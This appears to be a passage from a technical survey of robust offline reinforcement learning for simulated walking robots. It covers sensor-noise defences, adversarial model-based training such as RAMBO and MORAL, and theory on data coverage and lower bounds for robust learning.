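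Smoothness is the wrong goal where neighbouring postures need different actions. A few millimetres separate a Hopper's foot in the air from a foot on the ground. In an invented example, the best torque is −0.4 just before landing, while the leg is still swinging, and 0.6 just after, when the leg should push off. If the two postures lie within ε of each other, the penalty applies to the difference between the policy's torques for them. A policy that minimises its squared distance from the best torques, plus the squared difference between its own two torques, outputs about −0.07 and 0.27. The push-off gets less than half of the torque it needs, even when the sensors work perfectly.

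HalfCheetah's drop from 92 to 67 could be an example of this, although Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A weaker penalty would restore the push-off but reduce the protection.

If the height sensor really can be wrong by a few millimetres, adjusting the penalty does not solve the problem, because a single reading is no longer enough to determine which torque is right. Including earlier readings could be enough, since a foot that has been coming down for several time steps is about to land.

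### Using the history to recover the true state

Several later methods use this history. The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states, actions and the reward still to come. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* adapts it to flawed data by randomly switching off between 10 and 30 percent of the internal features that represent each input during training, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The paper reports that the model strongly resists false readings at test time, even after training on corrupted data. Because Decision Transformers have no critic, a value-based attack on one needs a critic from elsewhere, and a poor critic could again make the attack too weak.

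Other researchers try to remove the error before the policy acts. *Robust Q-Learning against State Perturbations* argues that smoothness penalties do not protect agents enough against strong attacks. Its method estimates the true state while staying pessimistic about what that state might be, and it cleans the observations with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. Earlier papers, such as *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), had already used diffusion models to choose actions offline.

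Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, built such a cleaner for offline agents. They argue that RORL's performance may decay quickly as the noise grows, especially on robots with many joints and sensors. Their diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) works as follows at each step:

1. It takes the noisy reading, the robot's last action and its own estimates of the earlier states.
2. It estimates the noise in the reading and removes it over several small steps. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
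3. It passes the estimated state to an offline policy, which another algorithm has trained in the usual way.
4. It stores the estimate for use at the next step.

The model learns by removing artificial noise from recorded trajectories, so it needs no new transitions. The policy does not have to be smooth, so it could keep its abrupt change of torque in the example of the landing foot.

Because each estimate depends on earlier ones, a small mistake can grow over an episode. A model trained only with the true history would have no practice handling its own mistakes before the test. Yang and Xu therefore train the model to clean several consecutive states, using its own earlier estimates as part of the history, and penalise the errors at every step. They report that DMBP makes existing offline algorithms significantly more robust to random noise and to attacks of various sizes. It can also fill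 in readings from sensors that have failed completely.

Comparing these results with RORL's original scores requires care because the error limits mean different things. Yang and colleagues add errors to normalised readings, while Yang and Xu add them to raw readings. The two methods can be combined, with DMBP cleaning the readings for a policy trained with RORL.

Later work has found practical limits to DMBP. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that the user must set the number of denoising steps by hand for each size and type of noise. In its experiments on mazes and a simulated kitchen, the best setting differed between datasets, and the researchers found it by trying several at test time, which would not be possible for a robot with an unknown sensor fault. They also built a version that forecasts an offset in the readings and subtracts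 it before DMBP removes the remaining noise. *ADG* (2025) adds that diffusion models normally need clean training data, so faulty sensors during the recording would undermine this defence as well.

DMBP still learns which postures are plausible from the dataset. If a push or a weak knee puts the robot into a posture missing from it, the model could treat a correct sensor reading as noise and replace it with one more like those in the dataset. The policy would then respond to a posture that the robot is not in.

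## Training against an adversary inside a learned model

A learned model of the environment can predict the disturbed outcomes missing from the dataset. Model-based offline learning fits a neural network T(s', r | s, a) to the dataset, usually by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the recorded rewards and next states as probable as possible. The policy then trains in the model as it would in a simulator, and it can train against an adversary there.

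The model is reliable only near its training data. If it wrongly predicts that a wild lunge ends in a fast stride, the policy will learn to lunge. Researchers call this model exploitation, and the best-known adversarial methods are designed mainly to prevent it.

### Turning the model into the adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, adapt the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues to a fixed dataset. Their method, RAMBO, has no separate adversary that pushes on the robot. The model itself plays against the policy by changing its predictions. The objective is

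max over π of ( min over T in M of V(π, T) )

where V(π, T) is the return of policy π in model T. The set M contains every model for which

average over the dataset of D(T_fit(·|s, a), T(·|s, a))² ≤ ξ

The adversary may choose any model whose total variation distance D from the maximum-likelihood model T_fit is small on the recorded states and actions.

Searching this set exactly is impractical, so RAMBO trains the model to minimise

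λV(π, T) − average over the dataset of log T(s', r | s, a)

The second part rewards the model for fitting the data and the first for making the policy do badly. A typical λ is 0.0003. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm fits seven networks to the data and keeps the five that best predict a held-out sample.
2. Starting from recorded states, it runs the policy in the model for two or five steps and stores the simulated transitions.
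3. It updates the critic and the policy with SAC, using recorded and simulated transitions in equal parts.
4. It updates the model with the loss above, then returns to step 2.

Step 4 uses the critic to identify which of the model's predictions hurt the policy. Suppose the critic values an action at 200. One simulated outcome brings a reward of 3 and a next state worth 180, for a total of 3 + 0.99 × 180 = 181.2. Another brings the same reward and a next state worth 210, for a total of 210.9. The update makes the first outcome more likely because its total is below 200, and the second less likely because its total is above 200. Where the data include what really happens, the fitting term works against this change.

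Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 D4RL datasets from three walking robots. Its scores totalled 826.2, compared with 773.0 for the best earlier method and 694.4 without the adversarial updates. However, they reported the best of three settings for each dataset, and one of the three had λ = 0, which switches the adversary off. That setting scored best on four of the 12 datasets, so the adversary's benefit must come from the other eight, apart from chance differences between training runs. Choosing the best setting also required running the policies in the real environment. When they chose with a rule based only on the critic's values, the total was 785.5.

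### Choosing among many models

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the models fixed and lets the adversary choose among their predictions. Its method, MORAL, trains 100 networks on the dataset. At each simulated step, the policy picks an action and the ensemble supplies ten candidate next states. The adversary selects the candidate with the second-lowest value, and the simulation continues from there. When a simulated episode ends, the simulation restarts from a random recorded state, so the user does not have to set a rollout length.

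If the ten candidates come from different models drawn at random, the adversary's choice is on average about the 18th lowest of the 100 predictions. With five candidates it would be about the 34th lowest, and with 15 about the 13th. On expert data for the Hopper, the score was 113.2 with ten candidates. It was lower with both a milder adversary (103.1 with five candidates) and a harsher one (102.3 with 15).

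MORAL also subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to half the largest spread that any network predicts for the outcome. The adversary can only choose among the networks' predictions, so if they all share the same optimistic error, even the worst prediction will be too good. The penalty then helps if at least one network predicts a wide spread.

MORAL averaged 86.3 over 15 datasets, and the next best method averaged 83.5. The table compares MORAL with RAMBO on the 12 datasets that both papers used.

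| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RAMBO | 68.9 |
| RAMBO without adversary | 57.9 |
| MORAL | 80.0 |
| MORAL without penalty | 72.7 |
| MORAL without adversary | 32.7 |

Removing the adversary lowers MORAL's score by 47 points and RAMBO's by only 11. A likely reason is that MORAL's simulated episodes can run for many steps, which gives the policy more chance to exploit the model, while RAMBO's end after five at most.

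Comparisons between papers need caution. Cao and colleagues list an average score of 36.2 for MOPO, an older method that penalises uncertain predictions, while a 2026 comparison gives it 70.3 on the same 12 tasks. Differences in tuning or dataset version can evidently affect scores as much as adding an adversary does.

### Unknown dynamics and changed dynamics

Both papers describe their methods as robust, but their D4RL scores come from undisturbed robots. The scores measure how well a policy handles gaps in the data, not how well it handles physical changes to the robot, such as a weak knee.

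RAMBO's adversary chooses from a set M of models that the dataset cannot rule out. Rigter and colleagues assume that the data come from the true environment, so with high probability M contains that environment, and the policy's worst value in M is a safe estimate of its real return. But recordings of a healthy robot are evidence against models in which the robot has a weak knee, and more recordings exclude those models from M more firmly.

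Adding a third gait, skipping, to the earlier example of the fast and cautious gaits shows how the two kinds of protection differ. The recordings contain many examples of the first two gaits but none of skipping.

| Gait | Healthy knee, true return | Healthy knee, range over plausible models | Weak knee, fitted model | Weak knee, true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 400 |
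| Cautious | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Skipping | 200 | 200 to 3,200 | 2,000 | 100 |

A learner that guards only against gaps in the data compares the gaits by their lowest plausible returns on a robot with a healthy knee, which are 3,000, 2,400 and 200. It picks the fast gait, which has the highest of these but earns only 400 when the knee weakens. More data would not change its choice, because its estimate of the fast gait's return on a healthy robot is already exact.

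A learner that guards only against the weak knee trusts its fitted model and picks skipping, with a predicted return of 2,000. The robot then earns 200 even with a healthy knee, because the prediction for skipping was a guess. Choosing the cautious gait takes both kinds of protection, with a minimum over the plausible models and over the faults:

max over π of ( min over T in M, and over δ in Δ, of V(π, T with fault δ) )

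The way RAMBO's set measures distance adds to the mismatch. The set limits the average squared distance over the dataset, so with ξ = 0.01 the adversary can choose a model that is completely wrong, at a distance of 1, on one recorded transition in a hundred. A weak knee alters almost every step. If it moved each prediction by a distance of 0.5, the average would be 0.25, so the set would exclude it even though each error is smaller.

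A more accurate model does not remove the problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats model fitting as a game in which an adversarial policy searches for the model's errors and the model learns to correct them. For offline use, it then trains a policy in that model while keeping the policy close to the data. A better model of the healthy robot leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, but it still predicts what a healthy robot would do.

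### Errors that grow along a rollout

A simulated episode feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model misses the true posture by 0.01 at every step, in units of the data's standard deviation, and any existing error grows by 10 percent per step because a leaning robot tends to lean further. After H steps the error is

0.01 × (1.1^H − 1) / 0.1

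This comes to 0.06 after five steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. By then the predicted posture is far outside the dataset, and the model has no basis for its next prediction.

RAMBO avoids this by stopping rollouts after two or five steps. Such short rollouts are a drawback for robustness because a push can take far longer to make the Hopper fall. The adversary can detect the danger only if the critic already gives leaning postures a low value, and undisturbed recordings may contain too few of these postures for the critic to learn that.

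Outside the data, the adversary has too much freedom. The limit on M applies only to recorded states and actions, so after an unrecorded torque the model may predict anything, such as an upright Hopper lying on the ground one step later. No real fault does that, and training against it does not prepare the policy for weak motors. The policy's best response is to avoid unrecorded torques, including the 0.71 that a weak joint needed in the earlier example. Reducing the adversary's influence brings back the opposite error of overestimating untried actions.

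The range of λ between no effect and instability is narrow. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied λ in RAMBO on medium-expert data for HalfCheetah. Values between 0 and 0.005 made no clear difference to the critic's values. At 0.05 and 0.1 the critic's values became hugely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Rigter and colleagues had also seen instability when λ was high and no effect when it was very low.

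The 2026 paper proposes a method called ROMI, which keeps the adversary close to recorded outcomes. It samples states within a distance ξ of each recorded next state and trains the model to predict a next state whose value is about equal to the lowest among them. If the recorded next state is worth 200 and the sampled neighbours range from 160 to 210, the model is trained to predict a state worth about 160. The user can set the amount of pessimism through ξ. ROMI clearly beat RAMBO on D4RL and on NeoRL, a similar collection with narrower data.

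ROMI's adversary resembles a changed environment more closely than RAMBO's does. It can move every next posture by up to ξ, which is like a small push at each step, and a fixed ξ does not shrink as more data are collected. But the paper uses ξ to control pessimism about the undisturbed environment, and high D4RL scores do not show that the policy withstands pushes.

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to measure returns against a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to minimise the learned policy's advantage over that reference. Copying the reference gives an advantage of zero in every model, so the learner departs from it only when it expects a gain even in the worst plausible model. But the reference controller may itself be fragile, and an advantage on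 a healthy robot is weak evidence of an advantage on a damaged one.

### Adding faults to the model

Some faults are easy to add to the learned model. If a motor delivers 70 percent of its command, the adversary can replace T(s', r | s, a) with T(s', r | s, 0.7a) for that joint without changing the network. The predictions are reliable only where the recordings contain torques close to the reduced ones. An icy floor is harder to add because no input to the network represents friction. The engineer would need a physical description of the change or a general limit on how far the adversary may shift the predictions.

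Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that leading offline methods score lower when the robot's transitions include random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percent of each change in state. Their method, ROMBRL, trains the policy against the worst model within a Kullback–Leibler distance ε of the fitted one. They then test the trained policy under disturbance.

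RAMBO updates the policy as if the model were fixed, although the model will soon be updated in response. ROMBRL treats the policy as the leader and the model as the follower in a Stackelberg game, where the leader moves first and allows for the follower's response. For example, if a larger torque would raise the return under the current model but let the next model update lower it sharply, the policy update accounts for both effects. The paper reports that ROMBRL had the best results among the methods compared on 12 D4RL tasks with added noise and on three simulated tasks of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. Without noise, ROMBRL matched the leading methods and beat RAMBO.

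This is direct evidence that a model-based adversary can help under disturbed dynamics, but the noise was small and averaged zero, whereas a worn motor produces errors in the same direction at every step.

The distinction between unknown and changed dynamics also matters in the theory behind ROMBRL. Chen and colleagues calculate how large ε must be for the set to contain the environment that produced the data. The required ε shrinks as more data is collected on the same states and actions, so an engineer who followed the calculation would get less protection against a weak knee as the dataset grew. To keep that protection, the engineer would have to choose a larger ε based on the expected faults.

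*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds protection after training, using a finished policy and a learned model to plan each action while the robot runs. It uses projected gradient descent to search a bounded set for disturbances that would worsen the outcome of the planned actions, and the planner looks for actions that withstand them. The paper reports significant improvements on simulated robots in altered environments. No network needs retraining, but the robot must run the search between actions.

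*JEPA-TTT* (2026) addresses a permanent change in dynamics by continuing to train the model after the change. The robot adapts to the fault it has, so it doesn't need to prepare for every possible one. This requires new observations, so the method isn't purely offline, and the robot must keep working long enough to collect them.

Tests suggest that policies learned from recordings can lose much of their performance when the robot's body changes. Qiao and colleagues' 2025 cross-domain method, which learns from recordings of two differently built robots, lost 42.1 percent of its HalfCheetah performance under the mildest change of body shape. Two competing methods lost 62.4 and 78.9 percent. The benchmark results for RAMBO and MORAL include no comparable figures, and Cao and colleagues themselves name generalisation as a key limitation of MORAL.

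### Averaging over models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline learning needs a worst case at all. They treat the true environment as uncertain and maximise the average return over plausible models:

max over π of ( average over models T, weighted by their probability given the data, of V(π, T) )

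The policy has a memory, so it can work out which model fits its situation and adapt.

They illustrate the argument with a two-armed slot machine. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only arm 0. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays arm 0, whatever arm 1 pays. An agent trained on the average tries arm 1 and keeps the better one. Suppose it needs ten of its 100 pulls to find out which is better. If arm 1 pays out 90 percent of the time, this agent earns about 90 points and the pessimistic agent earns 50. If arm 1 pays out 10 percent of the time, it earns about 46. It therefore risks 4 points for a possible gain of 40. On a robot, however, one of those ten tries could cause a fall.

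Without a penalty on unfamiliar actions, overestimation returns. Ni and colleagues counter it with long rollouts, whereas RAMBO uses short ones. After H simulated steps, the critic's target is the sum of the discounted simulated rewards plus γ^H times the critic's value for the last state. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in that value adds 95 to the target after five steps, but only 8 after 256. With long rollouts, the target depends mostly on the model's rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for many more steps.

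Their algorithm, NEUBAY, does this in three ways. It averages over 100 networks, using a single network for each rollout. It normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When the disagreement threshold was lowered to the 90th percentile of the dataset, the average score on the D4RL walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

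| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot arm handling objects (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a robot crossing a maze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average score was below the best conservative method's on every benchmark, but it beat RAMBO's 68.9 on the D4RL walking tasks. NEUBAY had the best score on seven of the 33 datasets. It ranked among the best methods on five of the seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with narrow coverage. A mild penalty for uncertainty barely changed its D4RL walking average and a strong one lowered it to 57.4, but on one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results support the claim that pessimism is not always necessary,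 but also show that it helps on some narrow datasets.

Averaging does not by itself prepare a policy for a weak knee, because recordings made with a healthy knee make weak-knee models improbable. An engineer could add such models and give the fault a probability p. In the three-gait example, the fast gait would then average 3,000 − 2,600p and the cautious one 2,400 − 600p. A policy that had to commit to one of these two gaits would choose the cautious one only if p were above 30 percent, whereas a worst-case learner would choose it whatever the value of p, as long as its set of models included the fault.

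A policy with memory, however, could run fast while the knee is healthy and switch gaits when the robot's motion reveals the fault. It would earn close to 3,000 with a healthy knee and 1,800 with a damaged one, which is better than either fixed gait, provided that the robot recognises the fault before it falls and the model predicts the damaged knee's behaviour correctly. NEUBAY's benchmarks do not test this because their robots are undisturbed.

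## How much data coverage a robust policy needs

The accuracy of a learned model's predictions about a damaged knee depends on which postures and torques the recordings contain. Broader recordings have often helped in experiments, but those experiments don't establish how broad a dataset must be. Theorists have worked this out for simplified problems, and they have also constructed problems in which no amount of the wrong kind of data helps.

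### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process combines an ordinary decision problem with a set of environments around the nominal one. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. They measure the distance between environments by total variation. For each state s and action a, the set contains every distribution P̃ over next states for which

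½ · Σ over s' of |P̃(s') − P(s' | s, a)| ≤ ρ

The radius ρ is the largest share of probability that an adversary may move from some outcomes to others. At ρ = 0.2, the adversary can lower an outcome's probability from a nominal 0.9 to 0.7 by moving 0.2 to other outcomes.

The adversary chooses separately for every state, action and step, a property called rectangularity. Because of it, a computer can work out the worst case one step at a time, backwards from the end of the episode, with the robust Bellman equation

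Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min over P̃ in the set of Σ P̃(s') V(s')

Here V(s') is the worst-case return from s' onwards. Rectangularity also makes the adversary stronger than many real faults, because the adversary can weaken a knee in one posture and strengthen it in the next. A policy prepared for every such combination may be more cautious than a constant fault requires.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The ordinary average is 9. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves a probability of 0.2 from the first state to the second, so the value falls to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

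With many states, a search over all possible distributions would be slow. The same minimum has a dual form that needs a search over just one number, η:

max over η of { average under P of min(V(s'), η) − ρ · (η − lowest V) }

where η is at least the lowest value of any state. The first term caps every value at η and averages the results under the nominal probabilities. The second subtracts ρ times the distance between the cap and the lowest value. In the example, a cap of 5 gives 4.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.5, and a cap of 10 gives 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7. No other cap gives more than 7, so the two calculations agree.

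A learner can estimate the nominal probabilities from undisturbed data. The lowest value is harder to estimate because it is the minimum over all states, including those the nominal environment never produces. If the action always led to the state worth 10, its ordinary value would be 10 and its robust value 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8. The difference of 2 depends on a state that has never followed this action. Earlier papers on total variation sets defined the distance in a way that ruled out this case, and Lu and colleagues prove that the dual form still holds when it occurs.

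Shi and Chi use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also excludes any environment that gives positive probability to something impossible in the nominal one, because the divergence is then infinite. The adversary can still make rare events much more likely, and with a radius of 0.1 it can raise the probability of a fall from 0.1 percent to almost 4 percent. According to Blanchet and colleagues, the amount of data that Shi and Chi's guarantee requires grows as the smallest positive transition probability shrinks.

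Neither total variation distance nor Kullback–Leibler divergence suits a simulated robot very well. In a simulator without randomness, each torque has one certain result, and a weak knee changes that result slightly. The total variation distance between two different certain results is 1, however similar they are, so a set with ρ below 1 does not include the robot with the weak knee. Blanchet and colleagues' definition of the set also allows the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the results are, but they derive guarantees for such sets only under total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence. For robots, these theorems are therefore more useful for deciding what the data should contain than for calculating how much to collect.

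### Pessimism about the data and about the environment

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the learner knows the nominal environment. An offline learner has only an estimate of it, which may be wrong where data are thin. Blanchet and colleagues handle both problems with what they call double pessimism. Their method, P²MPO, works as follows:

1. It fits a model to the dataset by maximum likelihood.
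2. It gathers every model whose predictions stay close to the fitted model's on the recorded states and actions. This set has the same form as the one in RAMBO, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.
3. It scores each policy by its lowest return over all these models and over every environment within ρ of each model.
4. It selects the policy with the highest score.

The score of a policy π is

J(π) = min over plausible models P of ( min over P̃ within ρ of P of V(π, P̃) )

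To continue the example, suppose the data narrow the probability of the state worth 10 to between 0.85 and 0.95. The worst plausible model has 0.85, the perturbation removes another 0.2, and the score is 6.5. With 100 times as much data, the range might narrow to between 0.895 and 0.905, for a score of 6.95. More data bring the score closer to 7 but never to 9, because ρ describes the conditions the policy may meet later and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

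As in the earlier example of the three gaits, pessimism about the data and pessimism about the environment cannot replace each other. With pessimism only about the data, the score would start at 8.5 and approach 9 as more data arrived. With pessimism only about the environment, the score would be 7 from the start, even if the estimate of 0.9 came from ten trajectories.

The resulting guarantee covers how much data is needed but doesn't address computation. Step 4 compares all possible policies, each under its own worst case, which nobody can do exactly for a robot with a neural network policy.

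### The coverage coefficient

How good the selected policy is depends on how well the dataset covers the places where a robust policy would go. Let d(π, P) again be how often each state-action pair occurs under policy π in environment P, now at a particular step of the episode. Let π* be the best robust policy, β the behaviour policy and P₀ the nominal environment. The robust partial coverage coefficient is

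C = max over steps, and over P in the robust set, of Σ over (s, a) of d(π*, P)² / d(β, P₀)

The sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical. It grows when π* often visits pairs that are rare in the data, and it is infinite if π* can visit a pair that the data never contain.

For a problem with S states and A actions and a total variation set, Blanchet and colleagues show that the worst-case return of the selected policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

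H² · √(C · S² · A / n)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Because the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The coefficient works in the opposite direction, so a dataset with a C of 100 needs 100 times as many trajectories as one with a C of 1 for the same guarantee.

As an invented example, suppose that under the best robust policy, the undisturbed Hopper is always upright at a certain step, but in one of the disturbed environments it is upright 80 percent of the time and sagging 20 percent. Assume for now that whenever the recordings contain a posture, they also contain the right torque for it.

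| Sagging postures in the data | Sum for the undisturbed environment | Sum for the disturbed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1 percent | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.00 | 40.6 |
| None | 1.00 | Infinite |

A recording without any sagging is the best possible dataset for ordinary offline learning at this step, but it gives no guarantee for robust learning. The recorded actions matter too. If 1 percent of the recorded postures are sagging, but the behaviour policy applied the right recovery torque in only 5 percent of those, the sum for the disturbed environment rises from 4.6 to about 81.

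The coefficient uses the data distribution of the undisturbed environment, so the recorded steps don't have to contain any disturbances. The engineer uses ρ to specify how far a disturbance can change the outcome of a step. But judging how bad a sag is requires knowing what the robot can do next, so the data must include the nominal outcomes of torques applied in a sagging posture. Recordings of a healthy Hopper recovering from sags would supply them.

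This works only if the set describes the disturbance correctly. An engineer who does not know how a weak knee changes the robot's motion cannot choose a sensible set and would need runs with a weak knee to find out.

Some earlier guarantees for robust offline learning required data on every state and action, or on everything that any policy might visit. Shi and Chi avoided this requirement for problems with finitely many states, and Blanchet and colleagues avoid it for a wider range, including some with infinitely many states. The coefficient C involves only the best robust policy, so the dataset may leave out gaits that policy would never use. This is hard to exploit in practice because nobody knows the best robust policy when the recordings are made, so C cannot be calculated in advance and it is safest to record widely.

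### A problem that defeats every fixed dataset

If a problem has few states and actions, a dataset can include them all. Otherwise the learner has to generalise from the recorded actions to the rest. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) constructs problems of this second kind in which even the best possible dataset cannot replace interaction. These problems involve no disturbance, since the learner is judged in the same environment that produced its data.

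The setting is discounted reinforcement learning with an infinite horizon, so episodes have no fixed last step. Zanette gives the offline learner several advantages. The best policy's Q-values are exactly linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and the learner must find the weights. For every recorded state-action pair, the learner sees the true reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many recordings of that pair. An assistant chooses the data in advance, knowing the whole family of possible problems but not which one the learner will face.

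In the construction, the agent first chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode, and a large collection of other actions. Each of these other actions is a vector a of d nonnegative numbers, with length at most 1, and the problem has a hidden vector w of length 1. Action a leads to a second state with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the episode. In the second state, the agent chooses from the same collection again, without the safe action.

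The problem comes in two versions. In the first, only the safe action gives a reward. In the second, an action a also gives a reward of a·w − γ whenever that amount is positive. Playing w then gives 1 − γ at every step, and since w always leads back to the second state, the discounted total is 1. The safe action is best in the first version and w is best in the second. In either version, the wrong choice lowers the discounted total by ½.

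The two versions differ only for actions that point almost exactly along w. At γ = 0.99, an action of full length must lie within about 8 degrees of w. With two dimensions, a handful of recorded actions would include one that is close enough. With many dimensions, the number of separate directions grows exponentially, and a fixed dataset needs an action near every one of them. Zanette proves that the number of actions must be at least

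γ · √d · ( 1 / (2^2.5 · (1 − γ)) )^((d−1)/2)

At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 5.7 million for d = 11 and about 13.5 trillion for d = 21. Zanette abbreviates it to roughly (1/(1−γ))^d, which shows the exponential growth but greatly overstates the size, giving 10²² for d = 11.

An online learner solves the same problem with d + 1 actions, or 12 when d = 11. It first plays each of the d coordinate directions, scaled by γ. The probability of reaching the second state after each action equals the corresponding component of w, so after d actions the learner knows w. It then plays w and sees whether the reward is 0.01 or 0. The theorem assumes that the online learner also sees exact probabilities. With ordinary samples, it would have to repeat each action to estimate them.

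The first d of these actions don't depend on w, so they could also come from a fixed dataset. W could be worked out from such a dataset, but the dataset would almost certainly not contain the action w itself. The online learner's whole advantage is that it can choose one action after seeing the results of the others.

The difficulty arises because the Bellman equation relates an action's value to the value of the next state, not to an observed total reward. Suppose an action has the value 0.99θ, where θ is an unknown weight, and leads without reward to a state whose best action has the value θ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the equation reads 0.99θ = 0 + 0.99θ, which is true for every θ. Recording this action a million times would not help determine θ, so the dataset has to contain different actions.

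These results show that hard problems exist, but most practical problems may be much easier. Zanette notes that if the number of steps H is fixed and the data are just as exact, d × H well-chosen state-action pairs are enough, and the exponential gap disappears. The Hopper also receives a reward for its speed at every step, so its rewards are not hidden in a tiny region. Still, the result shows that data cannot always replace interaction, however good the data are. This also applies to robust learning, because a robust problem with ρ = 0 is an ordinary one.

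### A state that undisturbed practice never reaches

Lu and colleagues prove that even unlimited interaction with the nominal environment can fail to help a learner at all when it is judged by its worst-case return over a total variation set. Their example has only two states and two actions.

The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In the nominal environment, the agent stays in the good state whatever it does. From the bad state, the right action leads back to the good state with probability p, and the wrong action does so with a smaller probability q. Two versions of the problem differ only in which action is right.

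Take ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and work backwards:

1. At the third step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
2. At the second step, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability towards the bad state. The good state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the right action and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with the wrong one.
3. At the first step, the agent is in the good state, and the adversary again sends it to the bad state with probability 0.1. The worst-case return is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 with the right action and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.75 with the wrong one.

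The wrong action loses the agent 0.04 per episode, which is ρ(p − q). In undisturbed training the agent earns exactly 3 in every episode and never sees the bad state. Its experience is therefore identical in both versions, and even a million episodes can't help it distinguish them. If it guesses, it loses 0.02 per episode on average, and no learner can do better in both versions. Lu and colleagues join copies of the example into longer episodes to show that the loss can grow in proportion to ρ times the episode length.

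They call this the curse of support shift. A distribution's support is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and here the worst case has an outcome outside the nominal support. A tiny nominal probability barely helps. If the good state led to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), then with H = 30 the learner would need about 36 million episodes for a single expected visit. Lu and colleagues report an error in a 2022 proof by Dong and colleagues that learning is efficient whenever the nominal environment gives every state a positive probability.

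Offline data that cover the bad state would easily solve the problem. With 20 recorded tries of each action in that state, the right action would have the better record more than 99 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues describe this as a separation between interactive learning and learning from well-covered data.

The offline learner in this example has access to the bad state and the online learner does not, so the comparison does not show that offline learning is easier to make robust. Every episode starts in the good state, and no action leads out of it. A dataset recorded by any policy under the same conditions would therefore lack the bad state too, and its coverage coefficient would be infinite. A dataset with good coverage must include episodes that started somewhere else, or in which something pushed the agent into the bad state. Given the same access, the online learner could also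 try both actions there.

### Which disturbances cause support shift

In the example, nothing the agent does can take it to the bad state. Whether this is true of a robot depends on the disturbance. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this.

A motor at 70 percent strength turns a command of 0.50 into a torque of 0.35. A healthy robot can command 0.35 and get the same result. An online learner in an undisturbed simulator can therefore reach any posture that a weak motor can cause, and any that a strong motor can cause if the torque stays within the healthy motor's range. False sensor readings also affect the robot only by changing which torques the policy chooses. For these disturbances, undisturbed interaction can in principle supply all the outcomes the learner needs.

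A push on the foot or an icy floor is different because it can move the body in ways that no combination of torques could. The robot may then end up in states it can't reach by itself, and if it does, Lu and colleagues' argument applies in full.

A learner may never visit some of the postures it can reach. An agent that maximises its undisturbed return gains nothing by commanding 0.35 when 0.50 works better, though it may still try 0.35 at random while exploring. Such random actions may explain part of the online agents' advantage in the tests by Ayabe and colleagues.

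### An assumption that makes learning possible

Undisturbed interaction is enough if some state has a worst-case return of zero, which Lu and colleagues call the vanishing minimal value assumption. The simplest way to satisfy it is to have a fail state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. The Hopper has one, since its episode ends when it falls and it receives no reward afterwards.

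With a lowest value of zero, the dual form becomes

max over η of { average under P of min(V(s'), η) − ρη }

and every quantity in it comes from the nominal environment. The adversary's best move is always to shift probability to a state worth zero, and the learner doesn't need data about that state because it already knows the value.

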